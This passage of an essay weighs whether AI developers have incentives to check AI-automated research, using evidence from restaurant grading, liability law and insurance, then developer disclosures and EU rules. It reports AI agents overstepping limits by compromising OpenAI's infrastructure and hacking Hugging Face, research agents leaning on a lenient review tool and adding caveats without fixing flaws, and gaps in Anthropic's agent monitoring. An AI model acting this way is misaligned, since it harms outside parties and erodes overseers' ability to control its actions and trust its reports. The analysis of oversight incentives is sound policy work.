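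Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article with the same title. They still found a decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began in 1994. The original method also produces the full effect across the region in the first three months of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a card.

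The epidemic is the more convincing explanation for most of the fall in admissions, but the new estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 10% reduction. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, so the effect of even a useful policy could be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue figures, so their work does not weaken the evidence that customers responded to the grades.

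Restaurant grading had already produced disappointing results elsewhere. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, focusing on San Diego and New York. Nearly all San Diego restaurants received an A, so the grades gave customers little help in choosing between them. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict later cleanliness, and arguments over grades took inspectors away from more serious hazards. Ho found no clear reduction in illness there.

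A later study was more favourable to New York's letter grades. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year in the city relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the five years before. This study had more years of data after grading began than the earlier one, but it compared one city with the rest of its state, so a regional outbreak could distort the result, as one did in California.

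### Surgeons who choose their patients

A restaurant can get a better grade by cleaning its kitchen, but some sellers can improve a published measure without improving their work. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study of heart surgery report cards by Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, which concluded that the report cards reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

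For example, suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. An operation carries a 2% risk of death for 80 of them and a 10% risk for the other 20. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If she turns away half of the high-risk patients, she can expect 2.6 deaths among 90 operations, a rate of 2.9%. Her record improves even though she operates no better. If a quarter of the patients she turns away then die without surgery, total expected deaths rise from 3.6 to 5.1.

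Statisticians can adjust the published rates for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon may notice risks that do not appear in the records and could turn those patients away. Similarly, a developer that published the share of its results that passed replication could raise the figure by replicating only the results most likely to pass. An outsider could prevent this by randomly choosing which results to replicate.

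### Volkswagen's rivals pay for its scandal

Inspectors visited Los Angeles restaurants about twice a year, whereas Volkswagen sold diesel cars with devices for cheating on emissions tests in the United States for about seven years before the Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation and reported in 2014 that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests.

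A seven-year delay would make skipping the hypothetical $10m check profitable for a developer that makes one release a year.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal also hurt German carmakers that had not taken part in it. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect using a before-and-after comparison and a model of demand for cars. It found that buyers valued these companies' cars $2,057 less on average, which cut their annual sales by an estimated 34.6%. Internet searches and Twitter messages also suggested that their reputations had suffered.

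In an earlier version of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2bn. Damaged reputation accounted for most of the loss, and buyers' move away from diesel added to it. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to the other German brands, which offset part of the loss.

These estimates come from one scandal, so anything else that hurt German carmakers at the same time could have affected the estimates. Buyers may also have reasonably suspected that companies with similar engineering had cheated too.

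The scandal reduced sales even though much of the harm from the extra pollution fell on people who hadn't bought the cars. Some buyers may have cared about that harm, while others may have worried about resale values or stopped trusting what German carmakers said about their cars. If customers react similarly to AI scandals, concern for their reputation could give developers some reason to pay for checks that protect third parties.

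But shared blame also weakens a developer's reason to check, because some of the harm from its scandals falls on its rivals, and it may lose customers' trust over a rival's scandal even if it does check.

Suppose five developers charge a premium for checked releases, and a scandal at any one of them would make customers stop paying it to all five. If each developer has a 5% chance of a scandal per release, a careful developer has only an 81% chance that none of its four rivals has one during a given release. This raises the minimum detection probability in the invented example from 11% to 36%. This is an extreme case, since the other German carmakers lost about a third of their sales rather than all of them.

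Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised restaurants tended to rely on the reputation others in the chain had built. A franchised restaurant's owner pays for its cleaning, but the whole chain suffers if customers hear that it is dirty. A chain can inspect its franchisees and end their contracts, but AI developers usually have no such power over their rivals.

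### Texas drillers who had to insure

Liability can make firms careful even without pressure from customers, but not if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Many small oil and gas producers in Texas were judgment-proof. If a well polluted the surrounding land, the company could go bankrupt and leave someone else to pay for the damage.

A 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance, often called a bond, for damages beyond their own assets. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set the price according to each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. So a careful driller could pay less than a careless one.

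Such a rule can make one driller more careful and drive another out of business. Suppose a spill would cost $500,000 and a driller has only $50,000. Careful work costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a spill from 10% to 2%. Without insurance, care saves the driller only $4,000 in expected losses, so he does not take care. With full insurance, care lowers a fair premium from $50,000 to $10,000, so he takes care if he stays in business. Care and the premium together cost him $30,000, so if the well would earn only $25,000 before these costs, he stops drilling. Society is then better off because the well was not worth its full cost.

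*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared how small and large producers responded to the law. Small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production the small firms gave up. Some high-cost production ended, including some that may have done more harm than good.

A group's record can improve just because its worst members leave, so the better record of small firms does not mean that every small firm took more care. The comparison could also mislead if something else, such as a change in oil prices, affected small firms differently from large ones.

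The bonding rule did not stop companies from abandoning wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic and left a wave of abandoned wells. The size of each bond depends on how many wells a company has, and a campaigner quoted in the article expected taxpayers to pay for plugging many of them. A bond much smaller than the possible damage leaves companies with part of their original incentive to abandon wells.

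### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

Large companies, like small ones, can avoid paying for harm. A large company can put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent may lose only what it invested.

Before 1998, American courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court settled the question that year in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which strengthened protection for parents in the parts of the country where courts had held them responsible more readily. Akey and Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with other subsidiaries, before and after the ruling, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*.

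Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The plants invested less in controlling pollution. Pollution-control work related to production fell by 15% to 17%, according to Sussman's conference slides on the study (*Discussion*, 2019). Akey and Appel found no evidence that the plants produced more or that companies moved production between plants. The rise in emissions came from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition.

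The evidence here that liability changes how much care a firm takes is stronger than in the Texas study, because the same plants polluted more without producing more. However, another change around the same time could distort the comparison if it affected only some parts of the country. The estimate also does not show how much care plants would take if nobody could hold them responsible, because the subsidiaries remained liable after the ruling and environmental regulations still applied.

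### Implant makers whose suppliers feared lawsuits

Liability can also discourage a firm from selling a useful product. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in the legal risk that American polymer suppliers faced when selling to makers of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially, while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, showed no significant drop.

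A polymer supplier may have little to gain from staying in such a market. Suppose it earns $1m a year from implant makers and expects $3m a year in legal costs if patients sue. If it cannot control how the implants are designed, making the polymer more carefully will not reduce those costs much, so it stops selling to them. Even careful implant makers then struggle to develop new products.

The study measured innovation, not patients' health, so it cannot show whether the missing implants would have been safe. Legal risk also rose at the same time as publicity about implants, and that publicity might itself have reduced interest in developing them.

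Galasso and Luo reached a more favourable conclusion in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study of lawsuits over medical devices. Lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected category but did not slow firms' patenting, and appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. Changes in how much the public could learn about injuries also substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Disclosure can therefore matter even if customers ignore it, because victims and their lawyers may use it.

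### More careful firms, or different ones

The three changes in liability had different effects, partly because some of the firms that had to pay could do more about the harm than others.

| Change | What happened | More care or different firms? | What a large, wealthy firm might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas drillers had to insure | Small drillers polluted less and produced less | Probably both | Change little and take business from smaller rivals |
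| A ruling protected parent companies | Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% | Less care at the same plants | Put risky work in a poorly funded subsidiary |
| Polymer suppliers faced more lawsuits | Implant innovation fell sharply | Fewer new products; the study did not measure care | Stop selling to customers whose products might harm people |

In Texas, insurers could charge careless drillers more. Parent companies could decide how much their subsidiaries spent on controlling pollution, so making parents pay gave them a reason to spend more. A polymer supplier had less control over an implant and could leave the market more easily than it could make the implant safer.

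An AI developer directly controls the checks on its own research, which makes it more like the owner of a polluting plant than a polymer supplier. It has less control over how another company uses its model. If hospitals could sue the developer over faulty medical software built on the model, it might run more checks, or it might forbid medical uses instead.

Whether a developer resembles a large or a small driller depends on the size of the possible harm. In the ordinary example, a serious flaw costs $1bn in total, which a developer worth $20bn could pay. Compulsory insurance would therefore add little to the incentive it already had under full liability. In the invented disaster, which costs $1,000bn, the same developer could pay only 2% of the damage, so it would be in much the same position as the small drillers before 2001.

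A wealthy parent company does not solve this problem if the law shields its assets from claims against its subsidiary. Suppose a company worth $100bn develops AI through a subsidiary worth $5bn. If the parent is liable, the $10m check on the disaster saves $40m in expected losses, so the company runs it. If only the subsidiary is liable, the check saves only $2m, so the company skips it.

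## What AI developers have disclosed about checking automated research

Most of the market evidence so far comes from other industries. Since June 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does and disclosed a little about how they check that work. All figures below about each company's own work are self-reported, and each company chose what to measure.

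### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

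Later in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which the non-profit Epoch AI developed. Where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August and that AI did none of it entirely alone.

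| Developer and date | Self-reported figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase | Counts lines of code, whatever their importance |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude led 26% of AI research and development | Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other work records |
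| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work | Counts running time, whatever the agents achieved |

An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Anthropic now says its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only production code. Much research relies on scripts and experimental code, so the higher figure may be closer to AI's share of the code behind research results.

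Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report's claims do not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were already using by March.

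The companies also have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its June figures. But both companies volunteered facts that make the technology look less capable or more dangerous, which they would have left out if they were only trying to sell it.

### The checks they describe

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If the amount of code has grown eightfold since 2024, an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code then would now need the whole working day to review it with the same care.

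Anthropic has responded by having Claude read every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. To test this, the company reviewed past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is an improvement.

The test is weaker evidence about automated research. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the result does not show how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote. An AI reviewer that shares the author's blind spots would do worse on such code. The test also covered only bugs that had caused an incident, and a flaw in a research result may never cause one.

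OpenAI's researchers still seem to supervise agents closely on long tasks. OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These researchers want the results for their own work, so they have a direct reason to step in when an agent goes wrong.

An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for measuring success, but undetected flaws are most likely in those tasks, so the figures omit much of what a customer worried about hidden flaws would want to know.

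Anthropic has published more about monitoring its agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took place. The monitor assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

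These systems monitor for dangerous behaviour, so an agent that innocently misreads its data and reports a false result would probably not trigger either.

Even for dangerous behaviour, the monitoring has had gaps. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report includes an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was the only lapse, or how many checks on research the company skipped without keeping a record.

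The August report also mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic plans to use only internally. Customers won't buy this model, so they can punish the company for careless work on it only if the model contributes to later products.

Anthropic's figures on computing power come closest to a budget for safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion spent on research driven by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same computing power as going to "safety monitoring", a much narrower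 category than safety work.

Under either description, the figures do not measure how much Anthropic spends on checks. Safety work includes research that checks nothing, such as developing a new way to train a model. Rerunning an experiment to confirm that a faster training method worked would presumably count as capability work. The figures also cover only computing power, so they omit the time people spend reading, which is the scarce resource in expert review.

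### A software company that doubled its output

More detailed evidence on whether review keeps pace comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. He chose to measure productivity by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the shared code.

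*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

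| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew to about 310 for every 100 at the start. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People did more reviewing overall, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout.

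When a reviewer approves code without comment, nobody can tell from the company's records whether the reviewer read it carefully and found nothing to add, or approved it without checking it. Similarly, a manager cannot tell from an expert's signature how long the expert spent on a report.

Reviewers seemed to treat AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from that first review to merging. The share of changes reviewed by people fell because there was more code than people could read, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

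The company's target probably did not encourage careful review. It counted merged pull requests, and a careful comment that delays a merge adds nothing to that count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of distortion.

This evidence comes from one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI. The changes in review are also simple trends over time, so other causes may have contributed. AI developers may review more carefully than this company because they know the technology better, or less carefully because they are racing each other. But Anthropic's account of its bottleneck is consistent with what happened at this company.

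### Why reverts can stay flat while hidden flaws grow

He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect more reverts if weaker review let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The researchers read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that they cannot rule out hidden downsides.

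A change is reverted only after someone notices a flaw and decides to undo it. The revert rate is therefore roughly the share of changes that are flawed, multiplied by the share of those flawed changes that people catch and undo. It can stay the same if more changes are flawed but people catch and undo a smaller share of them. The figures below are invented.

| | Before AI | More code, same care | More code, less care |
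|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Share with a flaw | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of flaws found and undone | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Flaws left in the code | 20 | 62 | 186 |

The last column shows more than nine times as many hidden flaws as before, although the revert rate is unchanged. Detection could plausibly fall this way because people who never read the code are less likely to understand it well enough to recognise a fault later. Even if neither rate changes, tripling the amount of code triples the number of hidden flaws.

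Growth in the number of changes can also lower the revert rate by itself. If developers revert 2% of changes one month after merging them, and merge 10% more changes each month, reverts equal only 1.8% of the current month's changes.

Developers may also repair a flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially when AI makes repairs easy. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer in He and colleagues' estimates, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. Reassuringly, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

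Flaws in research results are less likely to show than flaws in code. Faulty code may crash and have to be fixed, but a training method that makes no real difference can stay in use for years without visibly breaking anything, and later experiments may build on it.

### Two studies that AI agents ran

An AI agent can also pass an automatic test without producing sound research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble the data it learned from.

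The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the two results as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. They also supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent data.

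The main faults were in the reasoning. For example, one agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. A second team that reran the code would probably have obtained the same numbers, so replication would not have caught the error. It took expert readers to catch it, and they had already spent months on the same question. Most automated research will not have reviewers this well prepared.

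An AI reviewer raised many of the same objections. The agents could send it drafts, but it saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It warned, for instance, that testing six hand-designed statistics could not rule out better ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

The two agents could also consult outside review tools, one of which cost $60 per review. Another was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the lenient tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A team that wants to finish on time could deliberately rely on a lenient tool, like a company that shops around for a good credit rating.

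These checks are cheap enough for a developer to run on almost every result, but Kirgis and colleagues could not establish how accurate they were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A developer would need to test the checks on good papers too, and then require teams to act on the objections.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but developers have since released more capable models. The study is better evidence about which checks catch which faults than about how often today's AI research is wrong.

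### Proofs that outsiders can rerun

In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts that AI had produced. Only some came with machine-checked proofs, so customers and mathematicians can confirm those results much more easily than the rest.

An outsider can rerun a machine-checked proof, so she only has to confirm that the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, matches the theorem in the manuscript. Without such a proof, she has to follow the whole argument or rely on someone who has.

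Checking a formal statement can take much less time than checking an ordinary manuscript. Suppose an expert needs two hours for the statement and a week for the manuscript. She would need about six months to check 500 statements and about ten years to check 500 manuscripts.

OpenAI therefore has a good reason to pay for formal proofs, because anyone can see whether it supplied one and a proof protects its reputation against errors. This reason is much weaker for experiments.

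Anthropic's report describes an experiment that can be only partly checked. Anthropic's agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The starting point was the weak model's own score, and the best possible score was that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

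Anthropic could measure the agents' success because people had chosen the problem and the scoring method in advance. However, it reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to its production-scale models. An outsider with only the published score could not have discovered this, because testing it required access to those models. Customers depended on Anthropic to run the second test and disclose the disappointing result.

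### OpenAI's pauses in training

Developers sometimes accept delays for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, it shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

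On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its new Astra model into more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%.

OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the computing power this released. Their share grew by 17%, which implies that they had been using about three times as much as Astra. Total use in these workloads therefore fell by only about 2%. The restrictions left few computers idle, so most of the burden on OpenAI was the delay to Astra.

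OpenAI has not published an estimate of any sales or profit it lost to that delay, so the cost is unknown. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed, but they don't show how much it would give up for a check that nobody could see.

Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power OpenAI used for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs intended to test its safety and security improvements. These runs checked OpenAI's safeguards but did not establish whether its agents' research findings were correct.

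The company also had strong reasons to act, because the agents had compromised its systems and another company was a victim and could have made the attack public. We cannot tell from OpenAI's account whether it would have paused for as long if the same fault had stayed inside its own network. The August restrictions are somewhat better evidence of voluntary caution, since OpenAI based them on its own assessment of what Astra could do. But they came less than three weeks after the July discovery, when the company was already under pressure.

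*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that as OpenAI published these figures, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. This fits the racing models, in which each developer is more willing to delay if its rivals must delay too.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers may not keep promises they made before competition intensified. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explains publicly how the company will manage the risks of more powerful models. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and weakened its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

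Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It was concerned about one developer pausing to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing models. Anthropic repeated the concern in June, when it wrote that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. It argued that a single company pausing would change who was in front but achieve little else.

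This argument is serious, and it agrees with the racing models, in which a developer that holds back alone can lose heavily without making anyone safer. If the careful developer also does more safety research than its rivals, letting them lead could make the technology more dangerous.

But any developer can use this argument, and each judges for itself how careless its rivals are. The argument is also strongest when competition is fierce, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. Customers who relied on the old pledge now know that Anthropic can change such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

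thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the new policy for having no mechanism that would stop an unsafe release. He also objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to keeping the practical ability to pause, and worries that it will therefore not even consider doing so. These are one critic's predictions. They do not show that the company has since run fewer checks than it would have under the old policy.

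Anthropic's current position, stated in June, is that it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers do so too and everyone can verify it. It also acknowledged that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

Skipped checks are even harder to detect than training runs, which at least require a lot of computing power. A pact on checking would therefore require developers to let outsiders see their internal records. In September, according to Ghaffary, Anthropic reiterated a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

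## Laws, outside evaluators and insurance that bear on AI developers

Anthropic's plan to bring outside evaluators into the company is only a promise, and Anthropic could weaken it as it weakened its pledge to pause. A developer cannot get out of a law so easily. A law can encourage checks that buyers cannot see by making a skipped check more likely to be discovered, or by making the developer pay more when it is. In the invented example of the $10m check, skipping it saves the developer $6m. A $60m fine would offset that saving on average if regulators caught one skipped check in ten, but a $5m fine would be too small even if they caught every one.

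| Rule | Date of effect | Makes discovery more likely? | Makes discovery more costly? | Covers work inside the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but only after harm | Yes, for harm to individuals | No, with narrow exceptions |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, through large fines | Disputed |
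| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Somewhat | Slightly | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Somewhat | Slightly | Partly |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Possibly, through auditors | No | Yes, but it is voluntary |

### Court orders for evidence

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as the manufacturers of their software. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

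The directive's rules on evidence could expose skipped checks. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can require the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

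Suppose an AI model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a patient sues. The developer's files might show that nobody replicated the experiment behind its latest training method. Keeping no files would not protect the developer, because it would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption. EU countries must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts, so other customers could learn what happened. But this process starts only after someone has been hurt, and in the invented example 95% of unchecked releases have no serious flaw.

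A developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence is weak if an ordinary replication would have found the flaw. It also does not excuse a developer whose one check missed a flaw that another known method would have caught.

The directive removes some of the reasons developers expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. A developer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Its liability also stays the same if someone else contributed to the harm, so a patient hurt in a criminal attack on a hospital could sue the developer as well as the attackers. The patient would still need to show that the model was defective.

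### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses them money.

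In the invented example, a serious flaw costs customers and third parties $900m. If customers pay no premium for the check, the developer runs it only if it expects to pay at least a sixth of that, or $150m. Suppose $90m of the loss comes from injuries and $810m from business losses. Even if every injured person sued and won, the developer would pay only $90m under the directive, which is too little to make the check worthwhile. Business customers may have claims under contracts or national law, but they cannot use the directive's rules on evidence to pursue them.

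Each EU country must also write the directive into its own law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Finland and Sweden plan to make claims easier by requiring claimants to show only difficulty, not "excessive" difficulty, in proving their case.

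Products sold before the deadline stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. AI developers update their models often, so this exception could matter more for them than for most manufacturers.

### Who pays when a test goes wrong?

A developer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet sold there. A developer that used an unreleased model for its work in Paris might therefore be liable, but one that tested the same model in California probably would not be, even if the model escaped and harmed someone in Europe.

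The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove claims based on a developer's fault. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider effort to simplify regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims outside the product rules now depend mainly on national law.

The summer's hacking incidents, in which AI agents harmed outsiders during testing, revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law.

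The European Parliament debated AI liability on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialists and Greens called for new rules, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

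The AI Act relies mainly on duties and fines and does not compensate victims, which weakens Kokalari's argument. Altman's proposal would cover incidents like those that have already embarrassed his company. Neither his proposal nor liability for testing would do much about a false research result that the developer keeps internal, because outsiders cannot sue until the result causes harm. A developer would therefore have more reason to check that its agents cannot escape than to check that their experiments are correct.

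### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* explains that the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. These developers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

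A developer with $40bn of turnover could therefore face a fine of up to $1.2bn. Even a 1% chance of a fine that large would outweigh the $6m saved by skipping the hypothetical check. But a regulator would have to show that skipping the check broke the law, and the Act does not list every experiment that a developer must replicate. The fine could also be much smaller than the maximum.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

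BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing it on the market. This gives officials a chance to ask about a missing check before anyone is hurt. The companies must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

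The code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The safety comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which can look the same whether or not the developer checked its research. Two models built with the same faulty method might also share a flaw that neither model's scores reveal.

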